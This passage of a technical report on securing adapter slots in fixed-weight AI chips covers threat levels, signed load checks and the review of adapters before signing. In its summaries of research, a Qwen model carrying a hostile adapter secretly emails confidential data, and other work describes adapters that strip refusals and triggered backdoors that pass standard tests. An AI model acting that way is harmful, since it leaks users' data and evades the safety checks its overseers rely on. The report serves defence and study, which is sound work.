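| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups |
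| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders have much less money and expertise than the criminal groups at OC3, but they already have access. An employee of the signing authority would also belong at OC3.

The scale needs adapting for an adapter slot because RAND assumes that attackers at the three lowest levels, apart from insiders, start with no access to the target, whereas a chip's owner starts with complete physical access. A hobbyist with an OC1 budget and the card on a workbench can attempt attacks that ten professionals working over the internet can't. A claim therefore has to state the attacker's access as well as the level.

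RAND's matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, carry over less well because they describe how hard it is to steal a model's weights, and RAND explicitly left protecting a model's integrity out of scope. SL3 includes frequent comparisons of systems against a known-good configuration, but these would catch an unexpected adapter only if they covered the slot. RAND's benchmark for SL1, the lowest level, includes hardware with a root of trust, so it isn't unusual for a buyer to ask a chip vendor for one.

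A dishonest supplier needs only OC1 resources. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on adapters that removed nearly all of a model's refusals. A remote intruder may not need much more. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems or trick staff. They were considering theft of research ideas, but the same weaknesses could let someone into a server that loads adapters. A renting customer could be at any level, and a service open to the public should probably plan for at least OC2. An owner's level can understate the threat, because an OC3 team might publish a method that OC1 owners could follow.

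Anyone who cites a level should also state its numbers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a guide to arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks, gives its weakest attacker several weeks and equates that attacker with OC1, but RAND's OC1 allows only several days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND defines SL2 as a system that can "likely" stop most OC2 efforts, without giving a probability. A chip vendor could be more precise by reporting how many attempts its testers made and how many succeeded.

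The grades also go out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI available in April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 language models had, even to people without special expertise. Participants in an earlier RAND study had generally struggled even with AI assistance. An OC1 budget probably buys a more dangerous attack now than it did in 2024, so a claim should include the date of the tests and the AI tools the testers used.

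### What a perfect lock leaves open

Even if the load check never fails and every approved adapter is harmless, a jailbreak in the prompt can still make the model produce harmful output without using the slot.

An attacker also doesn't need an HC1 to get Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals. They can download the weights, remove the refusals on a rented GPU and use the altered model there. Bajic says that Taalas chose the model partly because it is openly available, and heise online notes that a compressed version runs even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer, though very slowly. RAND concludes that securing specific copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has made it public.

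The lock does deny this attacker the HC1's speed and low running cost. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, puts the cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, while Cerebras was charging $0.10 for the same model in February 2026. The Cerebras price is about 13 times as high, but ten cents would still buy 5,000 scam messages of 200 tokens each, so the cost of generating text is unlikely to hold a scammer back.

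The extra speed may not help much either. People read about five tokens per second, according to *AI baked into silicon*, a blog post about the HC1. An H200 GPU generates text more than 40 times faster than that, so the victim of a chatbot scam would barely notice the HC1's advantage. Speed would matter more to someone who wanted the model to do a lot of work between replies, or to produce huge volumes of text from a few machines.

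A lock on an openly available model is still useful because it protects people who use the chip in good faith. If an intruder swaps the adapter behind a school's homework helper, the pupils get a model without refusals, whether or not the intruder could have downloaded Llama at home. RAND's remark about public models concerns theft, so it doesn't apply to this risk. A vendor selling a locked HC1 should describe the lock as protection for a particular service and shouldn't suggest that it stops anyone from getting an unrestricted Llama.

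### Models whose weights were never released

The case for a lock is much stronger if the chip holds a model whose weights the developer has kept secret. Attackers then can't run an altered copy elsewhere, so the slot may be their only way to change the model's weights. They would also find it harder to make a hostile adapter, because they would have no copy of the model to train it on, whereas people who strip the refusals from Llama can download one. The developer could undo some of this advantage by offering a fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals without having its weights.

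All of this depends on the weights remaining secret. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked beyond recall by 2024. RAND also considers misuse easy for anyone who holds the weights. If a secret model leaked from the developer's computers, or someone read it out of a chip's ROM, attackers would be in the same position as they are with Llama. Every chip the vendor sells would contain the secret weights, so the vendor would have to protect the ROM as well as the slot, and a successful test of one wouldn't be evidence about the other.

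### Whether it matters that chips can't be copied

*AI baked into silicon* gives as a reason for optimism that misusing a model on a chip requires having the chip, whereas millions of people can download and copy a model file. The post adds that the chips likely to spread most widely will be the smallest and cheapest, and therefore the least capable.

This holds for the fixed weights as long as nobody has published them, but not for adapters, which are small, ordinary files that anyone with an unlocked chip of the same kind can download and use.

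If the slot is locked, the potential damage depends on how an attacker gets past the lock. If that takes physical work on each chip, an attacker who wants a thousand altered chips has to do the work a thousand times, so the difficulty of copying hardware limits the damage. But a leaked signing key would work on every chip that accepts it, and a software flaw could affect every chip with the same code. According to the post, a method for hacking the adapter memory is likely to spread once it exists.

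An attacker could also rent a chip if the provider runs whatever adapters its customers upload. The post describes a scenario in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices and alters them to make a private, perhaps portable, data centre for disinformation. This is far-fetched with current hardware, since a thousand HC1 cards would fill a hundred servers and draw about 250 kilowatts. It would be more plausible with small, efficient chips made for consumer products, though for an openly available model the same person could rent GPUs instead.

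The remaining argument is that the number of chips in existence caps how many machines can run an altered model at that speed. A manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold and can turn buyers away, which nobody can do with a file that is already public. However, the manufacturer can't easily take chips back after selling them.

### A data centre and a consumer device

The two most obvious places for a fixed-weight chip are a data centre and a consumer device, and they lead to quite different claims about the lock. Taalas's technology is more likely to go into data centres, given AMD's plans for it. A consumer device built around the HC1 is hypothetical.

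| | Provider's data centre | Consumer device |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine that loads adapters | The provider | The owner |
| Attackers who matter most | Remote intruders, dishonest suppliers, renting customers | The owner, dishonest suppliers |
| Who can touch the chip | Staff, and anyone who gets past them | Everyone who buys the device |
| Approved source, unaltered | The chip's load check, plus the provider's own checks | The chip's load check alone |
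| Current | The provider can withdraw an adapter from all its chips | A device that stays offline won't receive news of a withdrawal |
| Permitted on this chip | The chip's identity check, plus the provider's records | The chip's identity check alone |
| Safe in behaviour | Review before signing, plus monitoring of use | Review before signing |

The provider of a hosted chip could reasonably aim for this claim: "No remote intruder or renting customer at OC3 or below, acting without help from our staff, can make our chips run an adapter that is not on our current approved list." The claim has to exclude staff explicitly because RAND's OC3 includes insiders. The lock can't stop jailbreaks, but the provider has some other protection against them. Zhang points out that developers who keep a model on their own systems can update its safety filters, monitor its use and revoke users' access.

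Protection against the strongest states, which RAND calls SL5, may also be possible. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at that time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design that protects the integrity of the weights as well as their secrecy, and says developers could build it now with proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response. It is still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

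The provider's claim is of little use to someone who distrusts the provider. A regulator worried that a company will remove the refusals from its own model should treat that company as an owner holding the chip, even if the chip is in a guarded building.

For a consumer device, the claim has to be narrower: "An owner at OC1, with the device in hand, cannot load an unapproved adapter, and a method that works on one device requires the same physical work on the next." The second half matters because so many people might try. RAND rates the feasibility of a single operation, but the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If 500 owners each had an independent 1% chance of getting past the lock, the probability that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. The vendor of a popular device should expect some units to run hostile adapters, and should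 design the lock so that breaking one device doesn't open the others.

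## Reviewing an adapter before it is signed

A signature is evidence only that an adapter was approved, so the lock can be no better than the review behind it. The review has to catch both adapters made harmful on purpose and adapters that weaken the model's refusals by accident.

It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort, so the reviewer first confirms that the adapter belongs to the model on the chip. The reviewer then tests the model with the adapter applied, inspects the adapter's weights, and approves, repairs or rejects the adapter. Researchers have tried each step on ordinary hardware, and none is reliable enough to use alone.

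### Confirming the base model

An adapter is a correction to the particular weights $W$ it was trained with, so the product $BA$ is meaningful only when the chip adds it to that $W$. Two versions of a model can have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for the wrong version may load without an error.

Mismatches are common among public adapters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for adapters for two models, including the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 40 search results for each model and checked whether the adapter's settings file named the right base model and whether the adapter changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only six of the 80 passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 (66%) named a different base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15 of the 35 that loaded (43%)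 named a different base model, and ten of the 35 barely changed the weights.

Many of these adapters probably work well on the base they name. The figures measure how often a search result would be wrong for the searcher's intended model, which is the mistake a reviewer needs to catch.

The damage can be large but hard to see. One adapter's web page listed it for Llama 3.1, while its settings file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a set of four sound adapters, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell by a further 23 points. Yet on ten short prompts, its effect on the model's output was in the same range as that of the sound adapters. Comparing the two model names caught the problem, which a quick trial would have missed.

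The reviewer checks that the base model named in the adapter's settings file matches the one on the chip. This mainly catches mistakes, because a dishonest supplier can write any name in the file. The check is easier on a fixed-weight chip because the base model never changes, so the reviewer has only one version to compare against.

### Testing the model with the adapter applied

The reviewer should run the same tests with and without the adapter, using both harmful requests and ordinary tasks. Ready-made sets of harmful requests include StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, the set of 330 that Qi and colleagues used.

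The tests of ordinary ability show whether the adapter has broken the model, in which case an automatic safety score can be misleading. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made adapters that left the model repeating itself incoherently. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to detect unsafe text, classed 99% of the output as unsafe, but GPT-4o rated none of 300 such answers as harmful. A reviewer should read a sample of the answers before trusting an automatic score.

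A more serious problem is that a harmful adapter can behave well in a standard test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that got past its filters. Several of the resulting models looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly. They misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger or used a code the attacker had taught the model.

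The researchers gave an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. It investigated each model and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. They repeated this 20 times for each of the eight harmful models and five harmless ones. The share of audits that caught a harmful model depended heavily on what the agent could use:

| What the agent could use | Caught, with 1% false alarms | Caught, with 5% false alarms |
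|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard harm test (HEx-PHI) | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All the tools, including tests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate represents a single audit and the middle column is imprecise. Some of the false alarms were reasonable, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's refusals. When a second agent reviewed the reports of ten audits, the combination of questions and training data caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one audit.

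A signing authority should therefore ask for the training data, which was more useful than the standard harm test. But Egler and colleagues were imitating a company that runs the fine-tuning itself and knows which data it used. An authority that receives a finished adapter has to trust the supplier to say which data was used.

### Testing on the chip's own weights

These tests need to run on the chip, or on software that reproduces its arithmetic exactly, because the HC1's weights are coarser than the usual Llama's. A compressed model can refuse less often even when it still writes well.

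In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of six small models and various compressed formats. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. The largest drop was 68 points, in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B.

Seven of the nine cases used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats. Another 4-bit format produced no such cases, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether they occur. The 3-bit format produced one among six models, and the 6-bit format produced none. These results are weak evidence about the HC1, because Taalas uses a custom format and Kadadekar didn't test Llama 3.1 8B.

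Compression can also make a model refuse more safe requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights raised the average refusal rate for safe requests only from 18.6% to 19.1%, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2. A vendor therefore can't rely on an average from other models to predict how its own model's rate will change.

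A designer may compress the attention cache to save space, which can also affect refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes results for Llama 3.1 8B on 320 harmful requests. The model refused 65.3% of them with an uncompressed cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit one. At 3 bits the refusal rate rose to 76.6%, but the model complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused. A reviewer who looked only at the total would think the model had become safer, so it is worth comparing the answers request by request.

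None of these experiments combined compression with an adapter. An adapter might restore some of the lost refusals or remove more. A reviewer can find out only by testing the two together, with the cache settings customers will use.

### Inspecting the weights

Behavioural tests can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Inspecting the adapter's weights avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't require running the model at all. The usual method starts by splitting the adapter's correction into separate directions:

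$$BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and adds to the output along one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that effect. A program can use these terms to calculate how large the whole correction is, whether one direction dominates it, and how closely its directions match those of adapters known to be harmless. Researchers call these measurements spectral.

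Paul made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B to test whether spectral measurements could predict harmful behaviour. Ten were ordinary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced eight that made the model less harmless and six that made it less helpful. Ten more were calculated by activation steering, which involves no training, and the other four were left over from a pilot. Paul then trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the ordinary adapters from the altered ones.

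The classifier made no mistakes on 11 unseen adapters. It also perfectly separated the less harmless adapters from the less helpful ones, though that test included only five adapters. Across the 24 ordinary and DPO adapters, the classifier's suspicion score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of HEx-PHI requests that the model answered. This share averaged 11.2% for the ordinary adapters and 26.6% for the less harmless ones.

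Nearly all the suspicion scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between two groups and is a poor guide to how harmful a given adapter is. The less helpful adapters looked just as suspicious but raised compliance only to 15.3%. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise the training method, because the ordinary adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the altered ones from DPO.

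The results on the steering adapters support this suspicion. The classifier trained on DPO adapters rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Its AUC was 0, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The steering adapters made the model incoherent, so the failure might be specific to them. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't expect a classifier to recognise a harmful adapter made by a method missing from its training examples.

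A second experiment looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. For each of three models with two or three billion weights, they trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on another 50 harmless and 50 backdoored ones. All three classifiers labelled every test adapter correctly.

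This is a larger and cleaner test than Paul's, and it needed no knowledge of the trigger. But the backdoors used only two kinds of trigger, the same two in training and testing, and the researchers assumed the attacker would not try to evade the detector. They were also looking for backdoors in general, not safety removal.

For now, a weight inspection can flag an adapter for further investigation, but a normal result is a poor reason to approve it. A signing authority for a fixed-weight chip could at least calibrate its detector on the chip's one base model, though it would need examples from every training method its suppliers use.

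### Repairing or rejecting a bad adapter

If an adapter is useful but weakens refusals, the reviewer may be able to repair it without the data its maker used. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares a chat model's weights with those of the same model before safety training, and uses the main directions of the difference as a rough guide to where safety lies. Without further training, the method keeps the part of the adapter that fits those directions and shrinks each of the other parts by a factor of $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is larger for parts that dominate the adapter.

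Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, argue that one fixed set of safety directions can't work for every adapter. They trained pairs of adapters on eight subjects, with one adapter in each pair trained on safety examples and the other not. They found that the change that made a medical adapter safe had an almost unrelated direction to the change that made a legal one safe. Their alternative, neural weight translation, trains a neural network on such pairs to convert an unsafe adapter into an approximation of its safe counterpart.

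| Repair and test | Harmful answers before | After | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSULoRA, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.6% | 1.7% | Instruction-following fell 3.8 points |
| CSULoRA, Gemma 3 4B | 48.9% | 1.4% | Instruction-following rose 1.4 points |
| CSULoRA, as tested by Arazzi and colleagues | 54.1% | 43.6% | Answers 68% similar to those before repair |
| Weight translation, seven models | About 70% | About 13% | Answers 88% similar; accuracy fell 3.7 points |
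| Weight translation, 14 public adapters | 49.2% | 34.9% | No obvious loss on harmless prompts |

The two sets of results for CSULoRA are hard to reconcile. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a crude measure, counting any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, and tested adapters with a small share of harmful training data. Arazzi and colleagues used different adapters and judges, and were promoting a competing method. A reviewer should not assume that the strong figures in the first two rows will carry over to other adapters.

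Weight translation has its own problems. The average accuracy loss was small, but on Llama 3.1 8B it was 8.8 points. The seven models in the main test had never had safety training, so a chip with a chat model would need a translator trained for that model. Of the 14 public adapters, 12 improved but two became more harmful. The method also fails against a publisher who has a copy of the translator and prepares an adapter to withstand it. After repair, one adapter prepared this way answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the preparation.

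Repair therefore suits accidental harm better than attacks. If the reviewer thinks a supplier made an adapter harmful deliberately, the only sensible choice is to reject it. If the supplier is honest, sending the adapter back for retraining with safety examples mixed in is often better than either repair method. Arazzi and colleagues cut harmful answers to 2% this way, and the new answers were about as similar to the original ones as with weight translation. But in the GPT-3.5 experiments by Qi and colleagues, mixing in refusals undid only part of the damage. A repaired or retrained adapter is a new file, so it has to go through the whole review again.

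### Approving combinations

Adapters that pass separately can be unsafe together, so approval must cover the combination that the chip will load.

The closest published measurement is of ability rather than safety. Aharon and colleagues took four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that had passed their audit and added them all to the model at full strength. The model's score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, although no single adapter had lowered it by more than about five points. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving the strength of each adapter raised the scores to 70.5% on GSM8K and 56.1% on HumanEval. An approval should therefore specify the strength of each adapter and which adapters may load together.

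### How many harmful adapters get through

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. Consider a hypothetical authority that receives 1,000 adapters, of which 10 are harmful. Its screen catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it flags

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59$$

adapters. Only 9.5 of these 59, or about one in six, are harmful, and 0.5 harmful adapters pass.

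No published screen for adapters has shown that it can do this well against a range of determined attackers. The table puts the detection rates from Egler and colleagues into the same hypothetical:

| Screen | Adapters flagged | Share of flagged that are harmful | Harmful adapters that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: catches 95%, 5% false alarms | 59 | 1 in 6 | 0.5 |
| Auditing agent with all tools, 5% false alarms | 56 | 1 in 9 | 4.0 |
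| Auditing agent with all tools, 1% false alarms | 16 | 1 in 3 | 4.4 |
| Standard harm test alone, 5% false alarms | 52 | 1 in 18 | 7.1 |

The eight attacks in that experiment were difficult, so a real screen would do better against cruder adapters. The lower rows are still a fair warning about skilled suppliers.

A flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection, because most flagged suppliers have done nothing wrong. The authority has to budget for these investigations. In the hypothetical, people would investigate about five harmless adapters for each harmful one they found.

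Although the screen passes an average of only 0.5 harmful adapters out of ten, the chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, if its misses are independent. An authority that signs adapters on this scale should expect to approve a harmful one eventually, so it needs a way to make chips stop accepting an adapter it has already signed.

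## Checking an adapter's signature as it loads

With a load check, the chip loads only adapters that the signing authority has approved and not since withdrawn. The method is well established for ordinary software, and researchers have built most of its parts for AI hardware. But the checks that AI companies use today run on the host computer, where an administrator can switch them off. The closest published design for a check inside the chip has not been built.

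### The steps of the check

Suppose a law firm has an adapter for contract language. Version 6 weakened the model's refusals, so the signing authority has approved a retrained version 7. The authority hashes the new file and writes a short statement containing the hash, the base model, the version number and the chips that may run the adapter. It signs the whole statement with its private key, because if it signed the hash and the version number separately, somebody could present the version 6 file with version 7's number.

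The statement names the base model so that the chip can reject mismatched adapters, which are common on public sites. Aharon and colleagues found mismatched adapters for both Llama and Mistral 7B. Two of the four adapters they checked for one Mistral release failed the version check.

The signature should also cover a LoRA adapter's scaling factor, $\lambda$, which sets the adapter's strength in the adapted matrix, $W + \lambda BA$. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, ran a small test on two models, one of them the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The adapter changed the output when $\lambda$ was 2, but when $\lambda$ was 0 the output was identical to that of the model without an adapter. If the factor is in an unsigned settings file, somebody can change what an approved adapter does without changing its weights.

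The host sends the adapter, the statement and the signature to the chip. The chip should copy the adapter into its own memory before checking it. If it checked a file on the host's disk and copied it afterwards, somebody could swap the file in between. Li and colleagues prevented this in software. Their loader reads the adapter into memory, checks its hash there and passes those same bytes to the program that runs the model, without opening the file again. For each of three models, they gave the loader four faulty packages, with the wrong name, hash, key or size, and it rejected all of them. These tests show that the check works as designed, but not that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

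Once the chip has its own copy of the adapter, it hashes that copy, compares the result with the hash in the statement and verifies the signature using the authority's public key. The public key has to be stored where nobody can rewrite it, or an attacker could replace it with their own and sign any adapter they liked. The chip also checks the rest of the statement against its base model, its identity and the lowest version it accepts. It uses the adapter only if every check passes.

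Finally, the chip blocks writes to the adapter until the next load check. Otherwise, the host could load version 7, wait for the check to pass and then overwrite it. This is harder on a chip like the HC1, whose SRAM holds both the adapter and the attention cache. The cache changes with every token, so the chip must lock only the adapter's part of the memory. If the chip also has a writable codebook or layer maps, they need the same treatment.

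### Checking everything before using any of it

An experiment on a related problem suggests that a chip should verify a whole adapter before using any of it, even though checking and using one matrix at a time would save memory. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate in front of an accelerator running a language model. Both were on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. The host normally starts each job by writing 12 values to the accelerator, including the addresses of the inputs and weights, and the accelerator runs whatever it receives. The gate instead held all 12 values until it had verified them together.

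In hardware tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. In a software model, El-Hadedy found that a rule checking each write separately let through jobs that combined parts of two approved ones, while a rule checking the whole job blocked them all. The equivalent failure in an adapter slot would be accepting some matrices from one approved adapter and some from another, producing a combination that nobody had reviewed.

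The gate added about ten microseconds to each job. Checking a 14-megabyte adapter would take longer, since it is about 140,000 times as large as one of these 96-byte jobs, but the chip would check it only once per load.

El-Hadedy's gate would not secure an adapter slot by itself. It approves the address of the weights, not the weights stored there, so someone who changed the data at an approved address could still run the job. It also shares a secret key with the authority, whereas a signature check needs only a public key on the chip. The results hold only if untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure the FPGA, because a reset clears the key, the lock on the key and the record of past jobs.

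### Preventing rollback

Version 6 of the law firm's adapter still has a valid signature, so the chip has to record that the authority has replaced it. An anti-rollback counter stores the lowest version number the chip will accept. When version 7 arrives, the chip raises the counter to 7 and refuses version 6 from then on.

The counter must keep its value when the chip loses power, and nobody should be able to lower it. Chips can meet both requirements with antifuses, circuit elements that change permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. Each antifuse stores one bit, so a simple counter uses one every time it goes up. Petrie (2025) calculates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that about 2,000 antifuses would be enough to raise the counter daily for five years. An authority that raised the minimum version once a month would use 60 in the same period.

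Petrie also notes that the high voltage comes from outside the circuit that keeps the count, and an attacker might be able to disable it, which would stop the counter from advancing. El-Hadedy's gate records an approval as used before acting on it. A buyer could ask whether the chip likewise confirms that the counter has advanced before it runs the new adapter.

Counters also cause some trouble for honest users. If version 7 has a fault, the law firm can't reload version 5. The authority has to sign version 5's contents again as version 8. If every adapter on the chip shares one counter, raising it for the law firm's adapter also blocks everyone else's older adapters. Separate counters avoid this but take up more permanent memory.

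### Checks on the host

A program on the host could do all of these steps, verifying the adapter and then writing it to the chip. This is much easier to build than a check on the chip, and it catches mislabelled files and tampering during a download. But anyone with administrator rights on the host, including a remote intruder who gains them, can remove the program or write to the slot without it. A provider therefore needs more than a host check to claim that a remote intruder can't load an unapproved adapter. If the chip makes the check, an administrator can send it any file but can't make it run one without a valid signature, as long as the check has no flaw.

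The main standard for signing AI models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), leaves the choice open. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in a model with its hash, then signs the whole list with one signature. For an adapter, this would protect the settings file along with the weights.

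When OMS launched, it lacked some of what a load check needs. The format had room for extra information, but support for it was still to come, and OpenSSF was discussing fields such as the model version and the hardware used. OMS also accepts many kinds of key, including self-signed certificates. Anyone can make one, so whoever verifies the signature still has to decide which keys to trust.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a program that checks the signature against the other two. An administrator can skip the program or replace the certificate, which is an ordinary file on the customer's computer. IBM signs its Granite models, describes the feature as experimental and also leaves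 the check to the user. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, to make signing easier for people who publish models there.

Few organisations seem to verify models even at this level. According to the summary of a June DevConf.CZ talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), companies routinely sign and verify container images (packaged programs) but "almost never" do the same for AI models.

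Some newer tools check signatures automatically. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of computers. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes an add-on that verifies a model's signature before a program can use the model. If the check fails, the program doesn't start. The add-on checks only programs that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a program created without the label isn't checked. Sigstore called the add-on alpha software. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026), a notice from August, still lists that company's version as a technology preview. Red Hat's version also works in clusters without an internet connection.

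This check happens before the program starts, so it doesn't cover adapters that the program loads later. Red Hat addressed that gap in September 2026 with a set of controls for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. One vLLM setting lets anyone who can reach the server's control interface load an adapter while the model is running. The setting is off by default, and a warning in vLLM's code restricts it to local development, but Red Hat says finding it switched on in production isn't unusual.

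To show the danger, Red Hat reproduced another team's demonstration, in which a 35-megabyte adapter made a small Qwen model secretly email confidential drug data to an outside address. The model leaked data on both prompts that contained such material and behaved normally on two that did not. Removing the adapter returned the server to normal and left no file behind. (The email tool was a harmless stand-in, and the data was invented.)

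Red Hat recommends blocking any program that has the setting switched on, loading approved adapters only when the server starts, identifying each adapter by its hash, and limiting which other programs can contact the server. A company can apply the first rule across all its clusters from one place. These precautions are sensible for a data centre and would stop many intruders who hadn't taken over the cluster itself. But they all run in cluster software, so a cluster administrator can turn them off. They also don't require adapters to be signed. Red Hat says the signing tools already exist and calls using them for adapters "the gap to close".

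### Apple's adapter rules

Apple's on-device language model is the closest consumer product to a chip with an adapter slot, although its base weights are in rewritable storage. On iOS 26, macOS 26 and related systems, developers could train LoRA adapters of about 160 megabytes each for use in their apps. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a developer had to obtain an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants, before deploying an adapter. Apple's operating systems check entitlements through an app's signature, so the operating system enforced this requirement, rather than the app or the chip.

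Apple granted the entitlement to developers rather than to individual adapters. It told developers to evaluate their adapters for safety themselves, so an adapter from a careless or dishonest developer got no independent review under this rule. Developers could also train adapters and test them locally without the entitlement. The rule therefore mainly controlled distribution, and it did little to stop owners from changing the model on their own machines.

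Apple has since withdrawn the feature, saying in a reply on its developer forum, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that it was "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". The last version of the training toolkit doesn't work with the new systems. The licence used to require developers to keep their adapters compatible with Apple's current model, according to a copy of the earlier wording in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. The same clause in the current agreement requires only that they follow Apple's acceptable-use rules and maintain reasonable guardrails.

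Apple gave no reason in its reply. Upkeep may have been part of the reason, since each adapter worked with only one version of the base model and Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions across systems 26 and 27. A fixed-weight chip doesn't have that problem, because its base model never changes. Apple's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether adapters make sense on such a chip, but a vendor can no longer cite Apple as a current example of controlled adapters on a consumer device.

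### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's proposal, meant for chips that might be stolen or smuggled, comes closest to putting the whole check inside an AI chip. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each one disables a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, unless the block has recently received permission.

To get permission, a block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner. The authorising body signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block verifies the signature with a public key in mask ROM, then adds to its usage allowance. This allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. An old licence won't work because it was signed for an earlier number. Petrie puts the chance of a number repeating at about $10^{-25}$, assuming a million chips over five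 years.

Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 and about 0.75% of the 53 billion on the HC1. The public key needs only a few dozen bytes and could be stored in the mask ROM that a fixed-weight chip already contains, but nobody could replace it if the private key leaked. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one leak doesn't affect them all.

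Nobody appears to have built this. Petrie bases the size estimates on published circuits and analyzes possible attacks, but reports no prototype or simulation. The designer would also have to confirm that every route through the chip crosses several blocks. A fault in the blocks could stop a legitimate customer's chip from working.

More seriously for an adapter slot, the licence permits the chip to run without specifying what it runs. A chip with a valid licence would run version 6 of the law firm's adapter, version 7 or a hostile one. Petrie mentions licences for particular model weights as future work. The proposal also aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so it could meet its goal even if a determined owner unlocked one card.

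| System | What it checks | Where it enforces the rule | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS verification program | Signature on a list of file hashes | Host software that the user chooses to run | In use |
| Kubernetes add-on | The same signature, before a labelled program starts | Cluster software | Technology preview |
| Controls for vLLM | Server settings, adapter hashes and network access | Cluster software | Available |
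| Adapter entitlement | The developer's permission to deploy | Operating system | Ended with OS 27 |
| Loader inside a TEE | Adapter name, version, hash, size and key | Isolated software on the host's processor | Research prototype |
| Job gate | A whole job and its sequence number | FPGA logic in front of the accelerator | Research prototype |
| Embedded off-switch | A licence for a fresh random number | Thousands of circuits inside the chip | Paper design |

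### Withdrawing an adapter from a chip that is rarely online

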